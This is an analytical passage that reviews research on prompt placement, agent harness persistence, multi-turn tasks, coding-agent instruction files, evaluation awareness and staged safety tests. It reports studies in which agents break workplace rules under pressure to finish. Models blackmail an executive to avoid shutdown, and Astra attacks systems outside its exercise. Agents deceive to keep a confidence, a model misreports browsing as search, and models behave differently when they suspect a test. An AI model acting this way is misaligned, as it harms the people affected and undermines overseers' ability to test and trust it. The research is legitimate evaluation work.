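Position is easier to test than length because deleting an instruction leaves the same prompt wherever the instruction was. So if the wording and everything else stay the same, the difference in score between two positions equals the difference in the instruction's effect.

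In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) compared putting information about the user in the system prompt with putting it in the user's message. They told six models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, such as socialists or Christians, and asked for a description of each group. A separate program rated how negative each description was. For each group described, they calculated the difference between its most and least negative descriptions as the user's stated group varied. For every model except GPT-4o mini, this difference was larger when the information was in the system prompt. Placement had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

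But the wording differed between the two positions. The user's message contained only "I am" followed by the group. The system prompt identified the user's group and added an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", which amounts to a request for a slanted answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet said that centrists prop up economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but gave a neutral summary when the user's message did. Neumann and colleagues show that two different prompts have different effects, but the difference could come from the position, the extra instruction or both. Testing each wording in each position would have separated the two causes.

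*The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested identically worded instructions about how to carry out a task in the system prompt, in the user's message, in a tool description and repeated in more than one place. Compliance ranged from 26% in the tool description to 65% with repetition. That is a large difference for developers who keep rules of conduct in their tool definitions, as Claude Code does. Still, what the instruction asked for explained about four times as much of the variation in compliance as where it was placed.

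The better position for instructions also depends on the model. When Eliav moved a block of 160 rules between the system prompt and the user's message, the move made a difference for four of five models. Some of those four did better with the rules in the system prompt, and others with the rules in the user's message.

The claim developers often hear, that models neglect the middle of a long context, comes from tests in which a model has to find one passage to answer a question. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that a standing instruction is different because it applies all the time and the model isn't given a question that requires finding it. The pattern isn't universal even for finding passages, since Chroma tried eleven positions for its planted sentence and found no notable difference.

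### Rules in documents and the "continue" message

Many of the rules an agent should obey in a workplace are in a procedure it opens while working, not in the system prompt or the user's message. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow such rules. It has seven simulated organisations with staff directories, internal documents, chat and work tools, and 97 scenarios in which the agent cannot fully complete its assignment without breaking a rule. For example, a payment needs two signatures but has only one, and nobody is available to approve an exception, so the agent has to leave the assignment unfinished and report that.

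In one version of each scenario, the user states the rule. In another, the rule appears only in a document that the assignment points the agent to. The agent violates the rule if it changes the item the rule protects, such as by releasing the payment. A program checks for violations using the tools' logs and the final state of the system, and ignores what the agent wrote about its intentions.

The tests also varied what Lee and colleagues call persistence, which is a harness's pressure on the agent to finish. With persistence, the harness keeps completion instructions in the system prompt, adds a sentence to the assignment telling the agent not to stop until the work is done, and sends a message to keep going whenever the agent stops early, up to six times. The message begins with a notice that it does not come from the user. Here are the violation rates for four of the twelve models, all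 of them open-weight, and the average for all twelve:

| Violations (%) | Rule from user | Rule in document | Rule from user, with persistence | Rule in document, with persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.9 | 64.9 | 15.5 | 89.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5 | 66.0 | 12.4 | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.5 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 14.4 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Average of twelve | 4.7 | 32.2 | 8.5 | 43.6 |

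A third version of each scenario, which contains no rule and allows the action, gives an idea of how much the rule's effect changed. Without persistence, the models took the action in about 88% of runs of this version. A rule from the user therefore lowered the rate by about 83 points, and the same rule in a document lowered it by about 56, making its effect about a third smaller. The reduction in effect was more than two-thirds for Gemma 4 31B and almost zero for GLM 5.3. The average describes few of the models well, since six of them broke document rules at least half the time and the other six did so in at most 6.2% of runs.

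With persistence, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. Another model reviewed 98 of these cases and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Position probably doesn't explain the whole 27-point difference. The user's version also names the items that the rule covers, while in the document version the agent has to work them out from what the tools display, which may account for some of the difference.

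Persistence raised violations by 11.4 points for rules in documents and by 3.8 for rules from the user. The increase was proportionally larger for the user's rules, which were broken much less often to begin with. The automatic "continue" message accounts for at most half of the added violations. In the rest, the agent broke the rule before any such message arrived, when it had only the completion instructions given at the start. Lee and colleagues also sent the notice without the request to keep going. In 23 of 24 combinations of model and rule position, violations did not differ significantly from those without persistence. An extra turn therefore has little effect by itself, and the instruction to finish seems to cause the added violations.

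Telling an agent to keep working until a task is finished is a common prompting technique. Testing it only on tasks without a forbidden shortcut would show its benefits but miss any rule-breaking it causes. Testing a safety rule in the user's message and then moving it to the company handbook would also understate violations. They would occur in about one run in twenty in the test, but about one in three in the product.

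### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Benchmark questions usually state everything the model needs to know, but real users often start with a vague request and add details later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete tasks into pieces to measure the difference. One is a school problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he can build 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, the user, played by a second language model, first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready, then supplies the numbers one message at a time.

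Fifteen models received each task in three forms: complete, in pieces over several messages, and as a single message listing all the pieces. Scores with the list averaged 95% of those for the complete task, so cutting up the task apparently lost little information. When the pieces were spread over several messages, scores averaged only 61% of those for the complete task. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on programming tasks and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Splitting a task over just two messages was enough to lower scores.

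If anything, the design favored the models, because the simulated user eventually supplied every detail and the conversation stopped as soon as any attempt was correct. Answering too early hurt the models' performance. They guessed the missing details, proposed a full solution, and then kept parts of it after the real details arrived.

Laban and Hayashi ran each task ten times in each form and measured how much the scores varied. A model's score in its best runs fell by 16% on average, while the difference between its best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could usually still do the task, but they were much less dependable.

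The main result is a gap in performance level rather than a change in an instruction's effect, because no instruction was present in one condition and absent in another. Two follow-up tests with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini come closer to showing whether an effect transfers. The first varied temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. When GPT-4o mini received the complete task in one message, lowering temperature from 1 to 0 cut the difference between its best and worst runs from 16.0 points to 6.8. In conversation, the difference stayed at about 50 points. Temperature is not a prompting technique, but anyone who had tested this change only on single messages would have expected it to work in conversation too.

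The second test ended each conversation with a message that repeated everything the user had said. This raised GPT-4o's score by 17.5 points, from 59.1 to 76.6. GPT-4o scored 93.0 when given the same tasks in full, so no technique could have added more than 7 points there. An isolated test would therefore have understated the value of repetition, or missed it. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempt that the final message allows. In a real product, no one knows in advance which message will be the last, so it is more practical to repeat all earlier details in every message. Doing so added only 6.2 points for GPT-4o and 11.4 for GPT-4o mini.

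Later work disagrees about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models keep their ability but misread what the user wants, and their remedy substantially reduced the loss. Their view fits the finding that scores in the best runs fell only a little. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that even the leading models still do worse in conversation, but shows that training can close most of the gap. In this method, a model that sees the complete task teaches a copy of itself that sees the task in pieces. Models that are small by current standards (3 to 14 billion parameters) reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. The 39% drop was measured on models from early 2025, so developers should measure it again for whichever model they use.

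Earlier conversation can matter even when it has nothing to do with the task. Of the kinds of irrelevant text that Zhang and colleagues tried on GPT-5.4, a history of 20 other questions the model had already answered changed individual answers the most, and long chat sessions are full of such history.

### Instruction files for coding agents

A project's instruction file for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, combines all three differences because the agent reads it alongside tool definitions, code and earlier steps. More than 60,000 open-source projects have such a file. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help agents complete real programming tasks.

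Four combinations of agent and model attempted 300 tasks from popular projects that had no such files and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. Each combination worked without a file, with a model-generated file and, in the second set, with the developers' own file. A task counted as solved if the resulting code passed all the tests.

Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes is statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). The effect on cost was clearer. These are the average costs per task on the second set:

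| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

Across the four models, generated files raised costs by 23% and developers' files by about 19%.

The experiment measures the files' effect directly in a realistic context, rather than a level gap or a change in effect between two settings. The size of that effect depends on the measure. Agents used a package manager called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise, so the instructions had a large effect on behaviour even in a long context. They also led the agents to run more tests and read more files, which explains the higher cost, but the extra work did not produce more working solutions. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend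 leaving out generated files and limiting handwritten ones to requirements that an agent couldn't learn from the project.

Test results capture only part of what such files are for. Developers also write them to enforce a style or a way of working, and code can pass every test without following either. All the projects were in Python, which models already handle very well.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on tasks from three projects. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one. Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded in 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. When the agents could instead open the guidance as needed, which Anthropic now recommends, the success rates were 55.6% for Claude Code and 52.9% for Codex. These results are weak evidence that the files have no effect,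 because the study used only 15 tasks for one agent and 17 for the other. Khatri calculates that this design would miss a true 30-point difference more than 40% of the time.

Khatri found that when agents narrowly failed, they had usually understood the project but made a programming mistake, such as building the requested optimisation with a bug in it, which a file of project facts can't fix. A warning in one project's file that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes did seem to help. With the warning in its context, Claude Code started the full suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner. But the comparison rests on five tasks, and Khatri noticed the difference only after looking through the results, so the effect needs a proper test.

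## How signs that a prompt is a test change the model's behaviour

A test prompt is usually shorter than a deployed one, and it often looks like a test. It may ask the model to show its working, as an exam would, or present a dilemma too neat to have come up in real work. Exam-like wording can change the style of the answer, as any change of wording can. The model may also infer that the prompt is a test and behave differently for that reason. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

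### Exam-style wording

*Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared prompt wordings on GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. Each of its six scenarios presented the same tasks under two framings, at medium and high reasoning effort. Three scenarios compared an exam-style prompt with a product-style one on arithmetic and date problems. The table shows how the exam-style prompt changed the results, with medium effort listed before high. Answer-only compliance is the share of responses that contain only the answer.

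| Exam-style feature | Reasoning length (characters) | Accuracy (points) | Answer-only compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for careful, step-by-step work | +363 / +296 | +2 / +12 | −42 / −40 |
| Notice that someone will review the reasoning | about +1,300 / +1,100 | −4.2 / +8.3 | −4.2 / −25 |
| Exam header in Urdu | +493 / +145 | +8.3 / −12.5 | −4.2 / −16.7 |

In a fourth scenario, the model had to return only a repaired piece of code. At high effort, exam-style wording raised the share of responses in the right format by 26 percentage points, but no more responses passed the checks on the code itself. In a fifth, the exam-style prompt required exactly three article identifiers, and the model gave three in 35% of responses at medium effort and 25% at high. The other prompt allowed it to admit uncertainty instead, and about three-quarters of those responses contained no identifiers.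 In the last scenario, praise for confidence led to eight confident wrong answers, compared with four with praise for caution.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute these changes to the "scent" of evaluation, but their prompts also contain different instructions. The exam-style arithmetic prompts call for visible steps, while the product-style ones call for only the final answer. A model that shows its steps as instructed will therefore fail the answer-only check. Separating the two causes would require prompts with the same instructions that differ only in the exam-like header.

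The accuracy results are also too noisy to support strong conclusions. The second and third rows of the table come from 24 runs per condition, so a 12.5-point change is a difference of three answers, or about one standard error. In the first row, with 50 runs per condition, the standard error can be as large as 10 points. All the results come from one model and one random seed.

The study does show that a benchmark's standard wording can already contain a prompting technique. If that wording includes an instruction to show working, adding "think step by step" will probably change little. In a product that needs a single number as output, the same phrase could change the answers a great deal, and the product's code might no longer be able to read them.

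### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest method is to count remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning. The count depends on which remarks qualify. Under the grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and comments about a simulated environment both count. The count also depends on the model's phrasing. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because it refused more often and worded its refusals differently.

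A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting the transcripts that mention one gives a lower bound. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found that, in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts, the model showed signs of considering that it might be in a test but didn't mention this in its output.

Another method is to show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models this way on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model's score was its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

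Li and colleagues treat how often a model recognises a test when asked as an upper bound on how often it does so unprompted, since a model that fails when asked is unlikely to succeed unprompted. However, asking may itself suggest to the model that it is being tested, and nobody has checked whether models answer honestly. The answers also depend on which question is asked. On the same transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the request, but did so at least 89% of the time when asked about the request's origin.

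Every model also rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores on real conversations, when it should have explained none. Replacing up to nine of the final messages with the judging model's own did not remove this bias.

The gap between the two methods can be very large. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied both to GPT-5.2 at OpenAI. They also counted how often the model's reasoning dealt with grading or oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

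| Source of the transcripts | Identified as a test when asked (%) | Reasoning mentions an alignment test (%) | Metagaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100.00 | 0.00 | 29.06 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93 | 0.00 | 1.46 |

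The lower and upper bounds for the scheming tests are far apart, at 27% and 100%. The model seemed to identify tests mostly from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved people trying out the model or doing school assignments.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models tested, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But a probe can succeed by detecting any difference between the two sets of prompts, including layout. Probes also require access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use them on commercial models.

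*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) suggests that smaller models recognise tests mostly by their layout. As models approach 12 billion parameters, which is still small, they rely more on reasoning about the situation and on memorised benchmarks. Removing the exam formatting may therefore disguise a test from a small model but not from a large one.

### Whether awareness changes what a model does

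Recognising a test is different from acting on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

Some experiments have found that models' remarks about being tested affect their behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, edited models' written reasoning partway through a task. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes newer work by Knecht and colleagues in which such remarks had little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. The effect probably varies with the model and with what is at stake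 in the scenario, since a model that suspects a test has an obvious reason to avoid blackmail but not to change how it multiplies numbers.

Developers' reports now treat a model's awareness of being tested as a serious limit on alignment tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than its earlier models. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, Apollo gives a rate of 41.1% for Astra at the second-highest reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

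### Safety instructions in staged scenarios

Developers often rely on instructions such as "do not disclose personal data". Waiting for a real leak is a poor way to test these instructions, so researchers stage situations that give a model a reason to break them.

In the best-known scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Many models tried to blackmail him. Anthropic then added explicit prohibitions to the system prompt, including one against using people's personal affairs as leverage. This made blackmail less common but came nowhere near eliminating it.

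Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This correlation doesn't prove that the model's judgement about the situation changed its behaviour, since a model already inclined towards blackmail may be less likely to call the situation a test. Even so, the gap makes any single blackmail rate hard to interpret. Later in 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results on these scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often wrote that it was being evaluated.

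*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), a newer experiment, tests confidentiality directly. It simulates a company in which AI agents divide up work for their users over Slack, a workplace chat service. Two employees, Alice and Carol, have each told a colleague in private that they refuse to work with Bob because of past harassment. One of them has to be paired with him, and another agent keeps asking for "the actual obstacle". Seven open-weight models ran the scenario under three versions of the system prompt. The table shows the share of Alice's and Carol's agents that behaved in each way, out of 140 per version.

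| Behaviour (%) | No confidentiality instruction | General instruction | Strong, specific instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | 71 | 29 | 1 |
| Revealed that the user was unprepared for the other task | 25 | 12 | 16 |
| Made a false claim | 21 | 29 | 28 |
| Misled others using only true statements | 38 | 47 | 41 |

The strong instruction was close to perfect on the measure in the first row, but agents still revealed another fact from the same private conversation, that Alice was unprepared for the task she wanted. No agent that disclosed this fact treated it as confidential. Both kinds of deception were also more common with an instruction than without one, because agents that can't give the true reason often give another. Adding an instruction never to lie on the user's behalf did not help. With the strong confidentiality instruction, 30 of 100 agents made false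 claims when also told not to lie, compared with 28 when not told.

Some leaks happened because agents checked their messages too literally. Before posting, they typically made sure a message didn't name Bob. They did not consider that posting "the pairing on that ticket is a hard constraint for me" in a channel Bob reads would reveal the same thing.

These findings all come from one scenario, which Taraz and colleagues designed to leave the agents no good option. They removed the only coworker who could take Alice's place and told the agents not to hand the decision to anyone else. Some models showed substantial awareness of being tested, but this did not suppress the deception.

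Explicit prohibitions can work very well in other scenarios. For the Astra report, the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, it attacked simulated targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

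In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes pointed out actual flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the 60 attacks overstate the danger, and the prohibition would have fewer attacks to prevent in a real deployment. But Astra might also mistake a real system for a simulation. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers made this mistake and then acted outside their instructions.

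If a model suspects that it is being tested, researchers can overestimate or underestimate the effect of a safety instruction. Suppose a model never reveals a secret when it suspects a test. When it takes the situation as real, it reveals the secret in 60% of runs without the instruction and 40% with it, so the true effect is a reduction of 20 percentage points. If the model suspects a test in half of all runs, with or without the instruction, the researcher will measure 30% and 20%, a reduction of only 10 points. If it suspects a test only when it sees the instruction, and then in half the runs, the researcher will measure 60% and 20%, a reduction of 40 points.

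The last case is plausible because a rule against revealing a secret looks like a test when someone immediately asks for the secret. A researcher should therefore measure awareness with and without the instruction.

Staged pressure distorts the measured effect of an instruction even if the model doesn't suspect a test. In *Trilemma*, 71% of agents revealed the secret when they had no instruction, so an instruction could lower the rate a lot. If a product's agents reveal secrets in one conversation in a thousand, an instruction can lower the rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A scenario with one conspicuous secret also makes it easy for the model to see what the instruction covers, while real messages contain many facts whose sensitivity is unclear.

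The instruction's apparent value also depends on the goals set in the rest of the prompt. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, goals in the system prompt strongly influenced how deceptively GPT-5 behaved. Staged scenarios often include a forceful statement that only one goal matters, but few products would use such a statement.

### OpenAI's tests built from real conversations

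Building a test from real user prompts can make it look less like a test. OpenAI notes that many of its older evaluations already draw on production traffic. But some of these evaluations consist of prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly, so they are a poor guide to how often a problem occurs in ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues instead took a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with those in real traffic after the new model's release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

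GPT-5.2 treated these simulated conversations much like real ones on all three measures in the earlier table. It identified 5.12% of them as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.007% of the simulated conversations and contained metagaming in 0.076%, both somewhat below the rates in real ones.

The simulations also predicted the direction of change fairly well. In 13 cases, a kind of prohibited content became at least one and a half times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for the older, deliberately difficult prompts. The simulations were less good at predicting exact rates, and for GPT-5.4 their forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

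The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulator. They traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulator and the production software rather than to changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Real user messages are therefore not enough for an accurate test if the software around the model differs from the production software.

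Coding agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on files and outside services. OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools' responses, and this model can be given access to the original session, the matching version of the code, past tool results and read-only network services. With that access, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. Without it, the figure was 11.6%.

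Newer models may still notice that they are being tested. In simulations of coding work by OpenAI's staff, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% for the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI found a similar gap after excluding every task on which either model had mentioned being tested, so stated awareness doesn't explain Astra's better result, but unstated awareness still could.

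The method also misses rare events, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. The ChatGPT sample left out business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so its rates may not hold for a company's own product. Outside researchers can't obtain OpenAI's logs. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, which is still close enough to separate common problems from rare ones.

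All these figures are rates of misbehaviour under a model's existing instructions, not effects of any one instruction.

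## How a technique's effect changes when the model changes

The earlier definition of a technique's effect applies to one fixed model, but products rarely stay on one model. Companies release new versions every few months, and developers usually keep the old prompt. A technique measured on the old model may have a different effect on the new one.

### Why a technique can expire

Training determines what a model does by default. An instruction written for an older model becomes redundant if the new model already does the same thing, and restrictive if the new model's own approach is better than the prescribed one. It can also push a behavior too far. GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely by default than earlier models, so OpenAI advises developers who switch to it to revisit instructions like "be concise". Keeping them could make its answers too short.

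*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models from 2024 on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark. Llama and Qwen are general-purpose models, but Qwen has stronger reasoning. Mathstral was built for multi-step mathematics. The last column gives each model's best score when the prompt also contained worked solutions from the benchmark's training set.

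| Accuracy (%) | Question only | With "Let's think step by step" | With worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |

The step-by-step sentence added 14.1 points for Llama, which sometimes answers first and reasons afterwards, and 2.3 points for each of the other two models. Worked solutions raised Llama's score by 13 points but lowered Mathstral's by almost 10.

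Pushkin and colleagues think the worked solutions distract a model that already reasons well, because it also has to imitate their style and format. In a test that supports this, Mathstral scored between 81.6% and 83.6% when the examples were its own correct solutions, close to its score with no examples. The style of the benchmark's solutions therefore caused most of the harm. Still, the three models differ in many ways besides their training in reasoning, so the table can't prove that this training made the technique redundant.

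The scoring method can also make a technique look harmful. With one worked solution in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program searched its response for the benchmark's answer marker, but 86.9% when the researchers asked it to restate its final number.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, describes rules that helped GPT-4o but hurt its successor, GPT-5, though the evidence is weak. The rules allowed the model to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, not common sense. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't show up. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests twice, and the rules prevented this mistake. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 93% to 97% on 100 problems but lowered GPT-5's from 96.4% to 94.0% on 1,317. Khan attributes the drop to GPT-5 reading the problems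 too literally.

GPT-4o's gain is only four problems in a single run, which could easily be chance. Khan's version name for GPT-5 also contains a date ten months before OpenAI released that model, so it is unclear which model he tested.

### Five techniques on three pairs of models

Rudyk and colleagues tested directly whether techniques age. They took the programming tasks from Khojah and colleagues' study of combined techniques and ran them on an earlier and a later model from each of three families. They count the plain prompt as one of their five techniques and compare the other four with it:

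- two examples of an input and the correct output
- a request to think step by step
- a contrastive prompt, which combines the step-by-step request with correct examples and deliberately wrong explanations
- a request to think step by step and express the reasoning in code

Each model answered each prompt three times. Rudyk and colleagues started with 218 tasks and dropped 23 because they had trouble extracting code from at least one response, which left 195. The table shows gains over the plain prompt in percentage points, calculated from their counts of solved tasks.

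| Model | Examples | Step by step | Contrastive | Reasoning in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +4.3 | −0.5 | +3.4 | −3.1 |
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | −0.9 | +3.9 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.9 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.9 | −0.5 | +2.4 | −0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | +3.8 | +3.4 | +2.2 | +2.7 |
| Mistral Large | +4.8 | −1.5 | +5.0 | −1.7 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that how well a prompting technique ages depends on the model family. They suggest that newer GPT models already do much of what the techniques used to add, while Qwen models still benefit from examples and contrastive prompts, and Mistral models are in between.

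The GPT part of that conclusion depends almost entirely on the examples, whose benefit fell by 3.1 points, or six tasks out of 195. The step-by-step request already gave no benefit on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the contrastive prompt helped GPT-4o slightly more than it helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rudyk and colleagues report gains as a percentage of the plain prompt's score, which makes the fall for examples look larger, at 7.4 points.

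The study reports no significance tests or margins of error. If a technique changes the outcome on just one task in ten, the standard error of its effect with 195 tasks is about 2.3 points. The standard error of a difference between two such effects is about 3 points. Repeating the same tasks three times does little to reduce these errors, so most of the changes in the table are too small to distinguish from chance. The largest change is for Mistral, where the effect of the step-by-step request went from a gain of 3.4 points to a loss of 1.5.

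But the two Mistral models also differ in size, with 7 billion parameters in one and about 123 billion in the other. Rudyk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a newer version from that of a larger model. They also wrapped the smaller model's prompts in special instruction markers but sent the larger model plain text.

All six models date from 2024 or earlier. Rudyk and colleagues chose them because their training data ended before the tasks were published in February 2024, which reduces the risk that the data included the answers. As a result, the study includes no reasoning models and none comparable to those that developers use now.

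Khojah and colleagues also tested the techniques on two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B. These models solved fewer tasks, but the techniques' overall effect was consistent with that on the newer models. Statistical significance varied. This is evidence against the techniques' effects going out of date quickly between those generations, but the paper covers the comparison in only one sentence and leaves the data to its supplementary files.

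### The same model, measured twice

Both teams tested GPT-4o with the same prompts, so their results show how much an effect can vary when the model's name stays the same. On the 195 tasks, examples raised GPT-4o's score by 3.9 points in the original study, from 47.7% to 51.6%. In the replication, they raised it by 1.2 points, from 42.3% to 43.6% (the gain was calculated before the scores were rounded).

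In the replication, GPT-4o scored 6.5 points lower on average across the plain prompt, the prompt with examples and the step-by-step request. The effect of the examples also fell by 2.6 points, so the drop in scores was not the same for every prompt.

This fall is almost as large as the 3.1-point difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o that suggested examples help the newer model less. If examples really add 3.9 points on GPT-4o, they help it nearly as much as they helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, the replication's setup may also have lowered the gain on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2.6-point difference amounts to only about five tasks, so it may be chance.

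GPT-4o scored much lower the second time. The dropped tasks can't explain this, because the original scores hardly change when restricted to the same 195 tasks. Rudyk and colleagues suggest that their overall pass rates are lower partly because they used different Mistral models and left out the function signature, one of the original study's most successful techniques. But neither difference could lower GPT-4o's score on an identical prompt.

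Other differences between the studies might explain the different results. Rudyk and colleagues reached GPT-4o through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, while the original study used OpenAI's API directly. They also capped responses at 1,024 tokens. OpenAI has released several versions of GPT-4o, so the two teams may not have tested the same one. The replication didn't test these possibilities separately.

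### Step-by-step prompting since 2022

In 2022, models tended to answer reasoning questions immediately. That year, Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which used worked examples to get models to write out their reasoning. Kojima and colleagues' *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* then showed that "Let's think step by step" could do this without examples. Adding that sentence raised one OpenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%.

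By 2025 the benefit was much smaller. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, found that the request generally raised average accuracy slightly in models without built-in reasoning. It also made their answers more variable, so they sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have got right. Models with built-in reasoning gained little or nothing but took longer to respond.

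Such results could mean that writing out the reasoning has become less useful, or that models now do it without being asked. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, separated these possibilities by comparing the step-by-step request with two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's response and stopped it after 16 more tokens, leaving no room to reason.

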